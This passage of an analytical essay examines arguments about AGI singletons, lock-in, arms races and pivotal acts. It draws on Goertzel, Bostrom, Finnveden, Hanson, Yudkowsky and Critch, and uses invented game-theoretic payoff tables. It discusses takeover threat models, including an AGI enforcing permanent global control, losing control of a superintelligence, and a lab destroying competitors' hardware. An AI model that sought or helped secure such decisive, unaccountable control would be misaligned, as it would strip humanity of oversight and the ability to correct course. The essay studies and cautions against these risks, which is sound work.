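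They could also have AGI enforce the diversity. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good for an institution to resist all change except a few approved kinds, such as change through democratic votes or moral reflection. An AGI might then defend the right to dissent as reliably as it could defend a dictator. This looks like the best guarantee available, but it depends on alignment and is itself a form of lock-in. The founders would choose which kinds of change to approve, and later generations might be unable to correct a bad choice.

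### A temporary guardian

Another way to limit the danger is to give the singleton an end date. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed this in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). His "AI Nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than people, have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. It would suppress dangerous technologies while people worked out how to create a far more powerful AI safely. It would also help end disease and scarcity, and strongly avoid any action that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. Within 200 years, it would have to hand over the world to a more intelligent AI.

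Goertzel calls the length of the limit somewhat arbitrary and says that people could launch the Nanny again if they still had no safe successor. A year later, in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012), he also allowed for a version that would permanently prevent the singularity, the point at which superhuman AI would transform civilisation.

Goertzel accepts that someone would have to install the Nanny, either through unusual cooperation between the most powerful governments or by acting without everyone else's permission. He also considers whether its developers might secretly make it obey only them. He answers that others might capture and torture them for the password, and that an open, international and democratic project would reduce the risk. Fear of torture might restrain a small team, but it would hardly restrain a government with an army, or developers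 whose Nanny was already protecting them. An open project would help, but a party that acted alone would not be running one. Goertzel replies only "Oops" to the possibility that someone discovers a fatal flaw after the launch, when it is too late to undo.

The Nanny might also be no easier to build than the AI it was supposed to delay. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggest that building a safe one would require solving most of the same problems as building a safe superintelligence. Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* tries to avoid this by proposing a global surveillance state that uses only AI systems with limited abilities. Such systems should be easier to control, but they would leave more power with the people in charge of them.

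### The vulnerable world

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has also defended singletons, but Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* contains the most developed argument for global control. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

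Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if almost everyone refrained from using one, the few who didn't could destroy many cities. A different dangerous technology might tempt governments to attack by giving a great advantage to whichever side struck first. Protecting against both dangers would require policing that almost no individual could evade and some means of restraining any state.

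Bostrom suggests that such policing might have everyone wear a tag that records video and sound, while AI systems look for suspicious activity and officers review the recordings and intervene. If this cost about $140 per person each year, it would take less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. He warns that a world government would create a "single point of failure", and that even a surveillance system kept in reserve would risk "turnkey totalitarianism". According to The Next Web (2019), another of his possible remedies is to ensure that the world no longer has a large population with the ordinary human range of motives. That would give up much of the diversity that a good singleton was supposed to preserve.

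He treats the hypothesis as an open question and does not say whether the benefits of global control would outweigh the dangers. But his argument does not require the controlling power to be legitimate. He writes that, in theory, one superpower would be enough if it became dominant enough to impose protection on everyone else in an emergency.

Caplan had warned eleven years earlier that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for a world government that then turned totalitarian. He accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without decisive action. He and Bostrom therefore differ mostly over how seriously to take each danger. If extinction and lasting totalitarianism were equally bad, Caplan's figures would justify a single world state only if it cut the risk of extinction by about 25 percentage points. He wonders, though, whether an eternity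 of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction.

### Who decides what is good

Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, so the argument about arms races depends on little further agreement about values, but Bostrom's other three arguments depend on more. Socialists and libertarians disagree about which inequalities are unjust, settlers may disagree about what the resources of space are for, and somebody would have to choose the traits that evolution should favour. His phrase "of a good type" doesn't resolve these questions. That is reasonable in a short paper introducing a concept, but it lets readers supply their own values.

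Finnveden and colleagues observe that any group with a preference about the future could be tempted to stop the future from straying too far from that preference. Their example is a libertarian group that creates very long-lasting constraints against interfering with individual freedom. A church or a ruling party could do the same for its own doctrine, and each could believe it was building the good singleton.

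MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. That much doubt is a strong reason not to lock anything in yet, but a founder who is sure of his values has much less reason to wait. The argument that we should wait because our values may be wrong is therefore least likely to persuade the people most willing to impose their values on everyone else.

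## How the warning becomes a reason to seek control

A founder or a government that is sure of its own values can accept almost everything in the warnings about AGI and still conclude that it should try to win control. The reasoning has four premises:

1. One agent could come to control world affairs through AGI.
2. Whoever builds that AGI can direct it.
3. The resulting order would last.
4. My values are better than my rival's, or my rival will try to take control anyway.

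If all four are true, being first seems worth very large sacrifices. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs a similar case for a national race before arguing against it. In that version, AGI is feasible soon, sole control of it brings the power to dominate everyone else, a nation's safety depends on who gets that power, and some other country is racing for it or soon will be.

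### What the reader has to add

A reader who wants lasting power can find both a reason to think it possible and a sketch of how to keep it in warnings about singletons and lock-in. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and mind control let it prevent challenges from within. Finnveden and colleagues later explained in detail how AGI could hold an institution's values in place for millions of years. These writers describe what a dominant power could do, but they do not argue that any particular founder is likely to become one.

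People who fear that a small group will seize power through AGI assume that the group can make it obey, but people who fear misaligned AI think that nobody should count on this. On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky imagines trying to convince a friend that AI could be tremendously powerful and could also go wrong for everyone. The friend grasps the power more easily than the danger, so he runs off to help the people or countries he likes build AI first. Karnofsky calls this choosing the "competition" frame over the "caution" frame, and he worries in *How to make the best of the most important century* that people will overrate competition by default.

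The reader supplies the premise about values. The definition of a singleton doesn't specify who should run one, and MacAskill argues against lock-in on the assumption that everyone's values probably contain errors. Whether a rival will try anyway depends on the rival's plans, though the warnings make an attempt a little more likely because the rival can read them too.

### Ambition and prevention

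The last premise combines two motives. An ambitious seeker thinks an order under his own direction would be better than pluralism (the goal reading). A preventive seeker would prefer pluralism, but thinks a rival's order would be much worse than her own.

Someone who seeks control of AGI to keep a rival from getting it and someone who seeks it out of ambition may behave identically during a race, but they should react differently to news that the rival has given up. The first should stop, while the second should see an opportunity. Many scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, had joined because they feared a German bomb, but as *Are you really in a race* recounts, the Nazis had decided against a comparable project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left once this became clear in late 1944, and very few of his colleagues did the same. People can evidently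 start a project to prevent something and then continue it for other reasons.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a founder values pluralism at 80, a lasting order under her own direction at 60 and a lasting order under her rival at −100. If only one of them seeks control, that party wins 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise pluralism survives. If both seek it, each wins half the time. Seeking control costs the founder 10 whether or not she wins. All these numbers are invented. They give her the following expected values:

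| | The rival refrains | The rival seeks control |
|---|---|---|
| **The founder refrains** | 80 | 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 80 = −82 |
| **The founder seeks control** | 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 80 − 10 = 52 | 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × (−100) − 10 = −30 |

If the rival refrains, she loses 28 by seeking control (52 instead of 80). If the rival seeks control, she gains 52 by doing the same (−30 instead of −82). If *q* is the probability that the rival will seek control, she does better to seek it herself when 52*q* > 28(1 − *q*), or *q* > 28/80 = 0.35.

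She prefers pluralism to every other outcome. Yet she will try to end it if she thinks there is more than a 35 per cent chance that the rival will, so she may act even when she thinks the rival probably won't. If the rival has the same preferences in reverse, and the same fear, both will seek control and expect −30, when they could have had 80 each. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar pattern in a model of investment under uncertainty. In its "suicide region", countries race to AGI even though they expect to lose by it, because they expect to lose more by coming second.

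Now suppose that either order would be temporary and pluralism would eventually return, so the founder values her own order at 75 and the rival's at 40. If she refrains, she gets 80 when the rival refrains and 44 when it doesn't. If she seeks control, she gets 65.5 and 47.5. Seeking control now loses her 14.5 when the rival refrains and gains her only 3.5 when it doesn't, so it is the better choice only if *q* is above 14.5/18, or about 0.81.

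She thinks permanence would make both orders worse, yet it makes her much more willing to seek control. It roughly doubles what she loses by seeking control needlessly, from 14.5 to 28, but multiplies what she gains by opposing a rival about fifteen times, from 3.5 to 52. She thinks permanence would do little harm to her own order and enormous harm to the rival's. A warning that lock-in would be terrible can therefore push her towards attempting it, if she thinks mainly of somebody else's values being locked in.

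An ambitious founder would seek control even if she did not fear a rival. A founder who valued her own order at 100 would expect 88 if she alone sought control and 80 if she left pluralism in place. At any value above about 91, she would seek control whatever the rival did.

The argument for seeking control preventively can survive considerable doubt about its opening premise, that someone can win control through AGI. Suppose a lone seeker wins only half the time, and two seekers win a quarter of the time each. The preventive founder's threshold rises only from 0.35 to 0.40. If she knew a rival was trying, then with the same cost of 10 she would refrain only if a lone seeker's chance of winning fell below one in eight. How likely the premise is to be true is a separate question.

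### Two kinds of race

Two ambitious founders are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by competing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither competed. Two preventive founders are instead in a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Each will hold back if she is confident that the other will, so mutual restraint can last once they reach it.

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post from August 2026, argues that the possibility of losing control of AI usually makes it a stag hunt. In its model, neither side gains or loses if nobody builds superintelligence. A side that builds it alone gains *W* if it keeps control and loses *D* if it doesn't. Building alone is worthwhile only if the chance of losing control is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good,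 restraint can be stable once the chance of losing control exceeds 10 per cent.

This formula does not include how bad it would be to lose to a rival, which is usually the main reason people give for racing. A side that is sure its rival has stopped no longer risks losing to it, so the fear matters only when the side is unsure. In the illustration, if the founder rated the rival's order at −300 instead of −100, she would still hold back against a rival she fully trusted, but her threshold would fall from 0.35 to 0.175. Fear of a rival's order can make mutual restraint very fragile for preventive seekers, but it cannot make it impossible.

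*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a compatible result for two equally matched countries. Each can develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by neglecting safety. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from accelerating alone exceeds the harm that reckless development does to both countries. Otherwise, mutual restraint can be stable. In both cases, a country will want to accelerate if it believes its rival will.

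That last result depends partly on the assumption by Abraham and her co-authors that the shared harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country that joins a race already under way adds no danger. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger of an AI disaster. If joining a race makes it more dangerous, a rival's acceleration is a weaker reason to join than Abraham and her co-authors' model suggests.

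### Whether the builder can direct it

If alignment fails, no human contender wins. Suppose the winner in the illustration has a 20 per cent chance of losing control of the AGI, and the founder thinks losing control would be as bad as the rival's order. Winning is then worth 28 to her instead of 60, and her threshold rises from 0.35 to 0.61. If the chance of losing control were above 65 per cent, she would do better to refrain even if she knew the rival was going ahead.

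If the founder regards the two outcomes as equally bad, however, she may accept a surprising amount of risk. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a case in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control. It also thinks China has a 20 per cent chance of developing superintelligence if America does not. A government concerned only with national survival would count Chinese domination and human extinction as equally bad, so it would choose the 10 per cent risk. The physicist Arthur Compton made the opposite judgement when scientists considered whether an atomic test could ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. If the founder shared his view and rated loss of control at −1,000, her threshold would be about 0.92.

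Katzke and Futerman also point out that the premises conflict. To overwhelm every army and every competing AI system, an AI would probably have to improve extremely fast, before others could catch up or intervene. But that would leave its developers very little time to work out how to control it, and an AI able to defeat every army would be about the worst thing to lose control of. Greater confidence that AGI will bring supremacy should therefore reduce confidence that anyone could direct it. I think this is the most damaging objection to the argument, because it doesn't depend on predicting how hard alignment will be.

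Supporters of racing can reply that alignment researchers need powerful AI systems to study and to help with their work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a race shortens the time available at each stage. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation before a more capable one replaces it. They also argue that alignment would not remove other dangers, such as a country starting a war to keep its rival from winning the race.

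Even if AGI obeys someone, that person may not be the citizen or official who argued for building it so that "we" would win. Katzke and Futerman observe that only a few people would direct the system, perhaps in one company or one part of the security services. Those people would gain the same decisive advantage over their own country as over its enemies, which would make a coup much easier. A rival might also steal the system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum judged in 2025 that AI companies could not stop a determined state from doing so.

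### Whether one's own values are better

Every contender can say that its values are better than its rivals'. If five contenders each believe that their own values are the best of the five, at least four are wrong, so a contender's confidence is poor evidence that it is right. Some values can still be better than others. The scientists who feared a Nazi bomb were right that a Nazi victory would have been terrible. But to show that its values are better, a contender needs evidence that its rivals lack, such as a record of giving up power when the rules required it.

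The order a rival would impose may also be less bad than it looks. One commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* thinks most people in charge of superintelligence would produce very good futures in the long term, though their political enemies might suffer badly at first. According to the same discussion, a leader might also have a more personal reason to hurry, the hope that superintelligence will cure ageing in time to save him. Most of the people he puts at risk would not give that reason the same weight.

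Power could then change whoever wins it. *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) compares a single dominant AGI project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts those who use it. Cotton-Barratt suggests that people behave well partly because others reward them for it and punish them when they don't. Someone with enough power no longer faces these pressures, and subordinates may hide unwelcome news. People willing to act unethically are also more likely to gain power, and may learn to excuse what they did to get it.

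Cotton-Barratt's essay is deliberately one-sided, and he presents this as his current picture, formed partly by questioning language models about prominent theories. Still, he identifies a mistake a founder is likely to make when valuing her own order. She imagines it ruled by the person she is now, when she should imagine it ruled by the person she would be after winning a ruthless contest and ruling without opposition. If correcting this mistake lowered her valuation from 60 to 20, her threshold would rise from 0.35 to 0.67.

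A would-be controller might plan to have AGI enforce her present values before power could change them, but competing for control might already have changed her by the time she won.

Having better values also doesn't give anyone the right to impose them. Cotton-Barratt argues that everyone else would live at the winner's mercy, and that this is bad even if the winner is kind, just as slavery is bad even under a kind master. A founder who cares about this should count it as another drawback of winning.

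### Whether a rival will try anyway

American experts have been badly wrong about such races. In the late 1950s, many believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to close a "missile gap" that did not exist. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) argues that governments should therefore gather as much intelligence as they can and assess it soberly, though it accepts that some sprints for new weapons are justified. A false alarm does not prove that the original decision was unreasonable. If a rival's victory would be terrible enough, even a modest chance of it could justify starting work, but it would also be extremely valuable to check whether the rival was really trying.

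Observers also disagree about whether a race to AGI has begun. In 2025, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* treated it as evident that the United States and China were accelerating towards AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued the same year that no race had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries.

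They also warn that racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, a possibility the illustration left out by treating *q* as fixed. Suppose the founder thinks the rival has a 40 per cent chance of seeking control. That is above her threshold, so she expects more from seeking control (19.2) than from refraining (15.2). But suppose the rival would notice her attempt and become 90 per cent likely to seek control itself. She should then expect −21.8 from seeking control, which makes refraining much better. The claim that a rival will try "anyway" matters because it rules out this effect.

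Leaders' beliefs about AGI may matter more than the truth. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that a country could attack because it feared AGI would soon enable its rival to launch a disarming first strike, even if AGI could never make one possible.

### What would break the inference

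Verified restraint would help by lowering *q*. A preventive founder who could see that her rival was holding back would have no reason to proceed. Katzke and Futerman think verification is feasible because a superintelligence project would be large and easy to distinguish from ordinary uses of AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are more doubtful. They argue that military and civilian AI are so alike that inspectors would have to examine a country's military and economic secrets.

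*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* dismisses voluntary pauses because they leave the payoffs unchanged. That is a good objection if both sides gain by cheating, as ambitious seekers do. But preventive seekers need only a credible reason to trust each other, which a promise backed by inspections could provide. *Racing to the precipice* reports that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, so inspections would ideally show whether a rival was complying without showing how far ahead it was.

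Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, estimate when restraint would be stable. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. They assume that a country that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses to make its AI safe has none. If two countries are equally capable, the winner takes everything and both are fairly sure what it takes to win, their formulas imply that both will race unless the harm from a catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9 times, each will pause even if the other races.

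A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If the winner's advantage falls by 30 per cent, the same formulas give thresholds of about 0.8 and 5.9. The prize could be smaller because AGI may not overcome nuclear deterrence. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection, argues that even a country with an enormous lead in AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, because it could never test a disarming strike under real conditions and the rival could hide or disperse its weapons.

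Countries could also make defeat less disastrous. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States build up its resilience and its defences against AI-enabled attack, whoever leads in AI. In the illustration, this could matter more than anything else. If the founder could raise the value of life under the rival's order from −100 to 40, while her own order remained worth 60, she would refrain even if she were certain that the rival was seeking control. A country can also begin this work without its rival's agreement.

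Sharing control is another way to avoid a contest. If the founder and her rival could run AGI jointly, and each valued the result at 50, both would be far better off than in a contest with an expected value of −30 for each. Cotton-Barratt prefers several projects to one because they could compete to serve the rest of the world and punish any project that behaved badly, though he admits they might collude instead. He thinks an international coalition would be better than a single company or country, but would still lack legitimacy without the support of ordinary citizens.

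Reassurance would do little to stop an ambitious founder, who wants control even if nobody else does. Other countries could instead threaten her with a penalty, such as sabotage of her project. If she values her own order at 100, a penalty above 18 would deter her while her rival held back. Once she expected the rival to seek control, the penalty would have to exceed 82. Threats of sabotage would therefore work best before a race began. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that such threats could escalate to war if projects became so secure that only missiles could stop them.

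## Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether such talk starts the fight

A warning about singletons could help start a contest that nobody wanted, if it leads people who prefer pluralism to expect a rival to seek control. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in November 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, during a longer debate about how suddenly AI might overtake people.

### "Total Tech Wars"

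Yudkowsky imagined a state that learned to run researchers as software one day before anyone else. If advanced nanotechnology already existed, these researchers might make themselves a hundred thousand times as fast as people within an hour, and a million times as fast an hour later. The state could publish its methods, but it would have to trust that no partner was holding back a trick for running ten times faster. Carl Shulman, later a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the situation would leave such a project to a private company. He added that a state with a lead and a loyal population of software workers could disarm the world's dictatorships.

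Hanson replied on 29 November with an essay called "Total Tech Wars". He argued that because every new technology helps some people more than others, people can describe any of them as a contest, and any contest as a total war. If they believe that the other side wants total victory, that surrender is unacceptable and that one side's gain is always the other's loss, they may conclude that they must never cooperate and must allow little dissent or luxury at home. A total war, he wrote, exists "exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". It can start without open fighting, since a side may do best by quietly building up resources for a final blow.

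Hanson accepted that one group might win a great deal, and gave the example of brain emulation, the copying of human minds into computers. If a group made the last breakthrough when computers were already cheap, it could become enormously rich, and if it thought it was in a total war, it might turn its wealth into overwhelming military power. He also accepted that people with enough reason to think powerful rivals saw themselves in a total war might have to do the same. But he thought nothing in the technology itself required such a war. Companies that expected each other to pursue ordinary profits could trade and come to depend on one another.

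Hanson therefore asked listeners not to treat other people's discussion of total war as strong evidence that those people will wage it, and asked speakers to avoid giving listeners good reason to think so. He also pointed to the many governments that had wasted money on technology races because they overestimated the advantage of coming first.

A small rise in perceived danger might be enough to start a contest. In the earlier illustration, the founder and her rival each had a threshold of 35 per cent. If alarming articles raised both sides' estimates of the danger from 30 to 40 per cent, both would switch from restraint to seeking control, even though neither had gained new technology or ambitions.

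### Three technological landscapes

Yudkowsky objected that he would never have used a phrase as combative as "total tech war", which he thought might provoke violence even in the near term. He preferred "winner-take-all". In his reply the next day, "Singletons Rule OK", he defined a winner-take-all technology as one that, other things being equal, tends to give some local party the option of becoming a singleton. He argued that whether a technology has this property does not depend on what people say about it. The definition leaves open whether the party would take the option and what it would do afterwards.

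In the comments on Hanson's essay, Yudkowsky distinguished three "landscapes" that a technology might present to the people developing it. The names in this table are only labels for his descriptions.

| Landscape | If developers share their discoveries | If they keep them secret |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Nobody can dominate | Nobody can dominate |
| Steep | The leader controls only a small part of the progress and cannot dominate | The leader's advantage compounds until it dominates |
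| Cliffs | One developer may still make a discovery that lets it take over | One developer may make such a discovery |

Small differences can compound on a steep landscape. If one developer improves its technology by 10 per cent a month and another by 8 per cent, the first will be about nine times as far along after ten years. If they share what they learn, the gap need not grow.

Yudkowsky held that a prophecy could fulfil itself only on the steep landscape, where developers who expect a fight will stop sharing and one of them will come to dominate as a result. Distrust can't produce a winner on a smooth landscape. If the landscape has cliffs, one developer might win even when they all trust each other, because any participant might make the decisive discovery just after the last exchange, or leave the agreement and keep its own work secret while still reading what everyone else publishes.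 He thought nanotechnology was probably steep but that AI had cliffs.

Yudkowsky's restriction is right about whether a winner will emerge, but Hanson was worried about a fight, and people can talk themselves into one on any of the three landscapes. Two governments on a smooth landscape might sabotage each other's laboratories because both wrongly believed that the first AGI would rule the world. On a landscape with cliffs, someone may be able to take over regardless of what anyone says, but fear can still affect how carefully developers work and whether the winner takes over. Yudkowsky mentioned that developers might make binding agreements before anyone reached a cliff, and enforce them by inspecting each other's source code or by constant monitoring. They would be less likely to reach such agreements if they already saw each other as enemies.

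Yudkowsky made a stronger point when he said that silence would not make AI any less winner-take-all. If AI really is winner-take-all, people who avoid the subject will be unprepared. Hanson answered that anything can look winner-take-all if people expect others to treat it that way, so someone who claims that AI is far more so than any earlier technology needs separate and very good evidence.

### Two different fears

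Yudkowsky could not understand why Hanson disliked singletons so much. He wrote that some possible agents, given the chance to become a singleton, would not kill people, reprogram them or tell them how to live. He called the future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent". In that future, he argued, many independent powers, each able to attack the others, would spend vast resources on defence and waste more in a race to settle space. Nobody could stop a sadist from torturing enormous numbers of captive minds in a remote star system. He concluded that any satisfactory future needed at least some rules that held everywhere. If no AI could leap ahead, he would try to get such rules by having uploaded people set up a constitutional system under majority control.

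This view is risky to spread among ambitious people. Yudkowsky's safeguard was that the AI should not serve its makers' private values, but a founder could easily adopt his horror of a world without a singleton and ignore the safeguard.

Hanson conceded that people might well want a singleton if they could choose what kind, but he was wary of the war that might be needed to create it. When Yudkowsky asked what he would do if a winner-take-all scenario turned out to be true, Hanson said that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight to win or, failing that, to help the people who most shared his values win. Yudkowsky thought Hanson should instead be asking how to avoid a war in that situation. Although Hanson had warned against creating total wars by careless talk, his answer is a clear example of the preventive reading.

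Hanson wrote that if someone tells the world they are building an AI and plan for it to take over, that "sounds to me like a declaration of total war". He granted that the builders might gather a large coalition, might not favour themselves and might feel forced to act because other projects would take over if they did not. Yudkowsky protested that he was only writing a computer program. He said that he cooperated with the world whenever he went to the supermarket, that he liked internal dissent and luxury, and that his project had not stabbed anyone.

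By Hanson's definition of total war, this was a fair defence. But other people will respond to what the plan would do to them, whatever the planners feel. Hanson compared the builder to a person stepping on an ant. The person may make little effort, but the ant could reasonably see it as total war, and a person who announced the plan but underestimated the ant could be badly hurt. So if new AI systems cannot take over easily, projects that announce such plans could cause serious conflict without gaining anything.

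The danger is wider than Hanson's condition suggests. Even if a finished AI could easily take over, the project building it would be vulnerable until then, and an announcement would give its enemies a reason to attack early.

In another essay, "Stuck In Throat", Hanson accepted much of Yudkowsky's reasoning. He agreed that if an AI could go from far below human intelligence to far above it in less than a week, and nobody could prevent other attempts, the only reasonable strategy would be to try to be first with an AI whose aims were known and carefully chosen. But he found that speed hard to believe, since it was out of proportion to past growth and to what most AI researchers he had spoken to expected. Their quarrel about language therefore rested largely on their disagreement about how likely a sudden takeover was. Someone who thinks it likely will see warnings as necessary, while someone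 who thinks it very unlikely will see mainly the conflict that warnings could cause.

### A design that was meant to leave nothing to fight over

Yudkowsky told Hanson that he had gone to great lengths to reduce conflict over which AI people should build. If one project plans to impose libertarianism and another social democracy, they have an obvious reason to fight, but two projects that plan to ask humanity what it wants may be able to cooperate. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) had described how an AI might ask.

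Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there. It is in box B. Someone who knew this and wanted to help would not simply hand over box A, since Fred would have chosen B if he had known. Yudkowsky calls this informed choice Fred's volition. A superintelligence would estimate the volition of everyone alive, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had matured further together. It would then act where these wishes agreed.

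He wanted the AI to hold back more readily than it acted on humanity's behalf. In his first version, a strong and clear preference among 10 per cent of people might block a weak and confused one among 60 per cent. The procedure was only a starting point. If humanity's extrapolated wishes favoured another system, the AI would switch to it or shut itself down.

One of Yudkowsky's stated aims was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's starting instructions. He imagines a man named Dennis, who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. He also imagines that anyone may advise the programmers, but that they delete the adviser's name before reading the advice, so nobody can recommend himself. He then asks whether anyone would still advise them to listen to people like Dennis.

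Yudkowsky then supposes that al-Qaeda has unusually careful programmers building a superintelligence, who are afraid of ruining the future of Islam by mistake. They ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew doing the same work. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he would refuse. They need advice that could rescue even someone with completely wrong values, and that he would accept because he would want them to follow it too. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell the American not to trust his present self and to include the whole world in the extrapolation, and Yudkowsky follows that advice himself.

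The argument is ingenious, but it mostly reassures people who were unlikely to start a fight. Yudkowsky sets aside projects run by people like Dennis or by people not cautious enough to doubt their own values. He then asks whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over, and answers, "I honestly don't know." Dennis gains nothing by agreeing, and a founder who is certain of her values has no reason to put them to a worldwide vote.

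Even cautious people would still have something to fight over. Yudkowsky admits that different starting definitions might lead to different final results, and that the programmers' choices could greatly affect humanity's future. If the first definition gave an unacceptable result, he would let the programmers try perhaps three in all. This gives them far less influence than writing the AI's values directly, but a rival might still want to be the one choosing the definitions.

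A minority might have more serious grounds for resistance. Yudkowsky considers it a real possibility that only 20 per cent of people would turn out to be kind, and that the other 80 per cent might vote to exclude them, or to let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. He still refuses to write a bill of rights into the starting instructions, because that would impose the programmers' morality on everyone and because he expects he would get at least three rights out of ten wrong. He would instead rely on a "Last Judge", who could look at the predicted outcome and stop the AI but not steer it.

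The Last Judge creates a problem of its own. Yudkowsky says that if the al-Qaeda programmers needed one, he would advise them to set up many safeguards. He would want them to go on imagining that Islam triumphs, rather than discover that everybody ends up an atheist and be tempted to meddle. The peace he hopes for therefore depends partly on ignorance. Each side can accept the procedure while it expects to be proved right, but a side that learned it was going to lose would again have a reason to fight.

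Good intentions also wouldn't be enough to earn a rival's trust. The rival would need to know that the project would consult humanity and not substitute its own values at the last moment. From outside, an honest project might look much the same as one run by Dennis. Publishing the design would help only if outsiders could check that the programmers had followed it.

Finally, the AI would have to be capable of all this. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference article, presents the proposal as a use for an extremely advanced AGI whose makers are extremely confident that they can align it on complicated goals. That leaves open what the makers of an earlier, less reliable AGI should do with it.

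### Critch on planning one decisive act

Some people who worried about extinction argued that the first makers of a safe AGI should use it to stop everyone else from building AGI. They called this a "pivotal act", a single action large enough to turn humanity away from disaster. Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, reported hearing the argument from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom were clearly serious. They reasoned that AGI could cause extinction and that some other project would eventually build an unsafe one unless stopped, so the first safe project should destroy its competitors' hardware.

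Critch accepted the two premises, with the correction that the world, not just the leading project, allows others to continue. He rejected the conclusion because the leading project would not have to act alone. Before it built AGI, it would probably develop other surprising capabilities. It could show these to influential outsiders who had not thought them possible, and those outsiders could help bring in regulation.

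He also argued that the plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. A project that intended to attack its competitors would have to hire people who could tolerate that hostility towards the rest of the world. They would find it hard to work in good faith with other institutions, and as the staff grew they would begin to suspect one another of disloyalty. If they got a powerful technology, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves. Meanwhile, the intention would leak as employees changed jobs. Other companies would fear for their property and perhaps their physical safety, and would take more risks to avoid coming second.

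These are predictions, and Critch gives no case of a laboratory that suffered in this way. He noted that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold the philosophy he was criticising. But his argument improves on Hanson's by also giving a reason not to plan a takeover in secret. A project persuaded by Hanson's objection to announcing a takeover might keep the plan and stop talking about it, which would leave outsiders less able to resist or regulate it. If Critch is right that such intentions leak, secrecy will not work for long, and a project that doesn't want to frighten its rivals has to give up the plan.

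Critch thought humanity should have ways of disabling dangerous hardware to stop a runaway AI in an emergency, but that AGI developers should not be the ones planning to build them. In the comments on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, one reader replied that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and asked what good it does to assign the job to the United Nations if nobody can persuade it to care. The reader agreed that urging laboratories to act by force might be the worst of both worlds, because such talk is harmful and the people urging force have little influence over the laboratories.

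This is a difficulty for Critch, and his follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, only partly resolves it. He proposes that many people and institutions could change humanity's course through many separate actions. He accepts that this takes more coordination, but thinks it may be more practical and require less extreme risks. This won't reassure someone who expects governments to do nothing. But that view leaves open why all governments would trust a small team once it had AGI, if the team could not persuade any of them to act beforehand.

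### When a true idea does harm

Hanson and Critch were concerned with what talk reveals about the speaker's plans. A warning may also do harm by teaching the listener something. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) classified the ways in which true information can cause harm or help someone cause it. An idea hazard is the risk from spreading a general idea without details. For instance, the idea of building a bomb from nuclear fission may be all that a suitably prepared developer needs. An attention hazard arises when people draw attention to something already public. Experts who write about a society's worst weaknesses, for example, help an adversary choose among countless ways of doing harm.

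Both apply to the singleton. Bostrom's 2005 definition named a kind of supremacy that AI might make attainable, and each later warning makes it more prominent among the things a powerful person might do with AGI. Further discussion could still do harm, even though the idea has been public for two decades. Bostrom also describes an evocation hazard, in which a vivid description stirs up feelings that dry prose would not. Yudkowsky objected to the phrase "total tech war" for this kind of reason.

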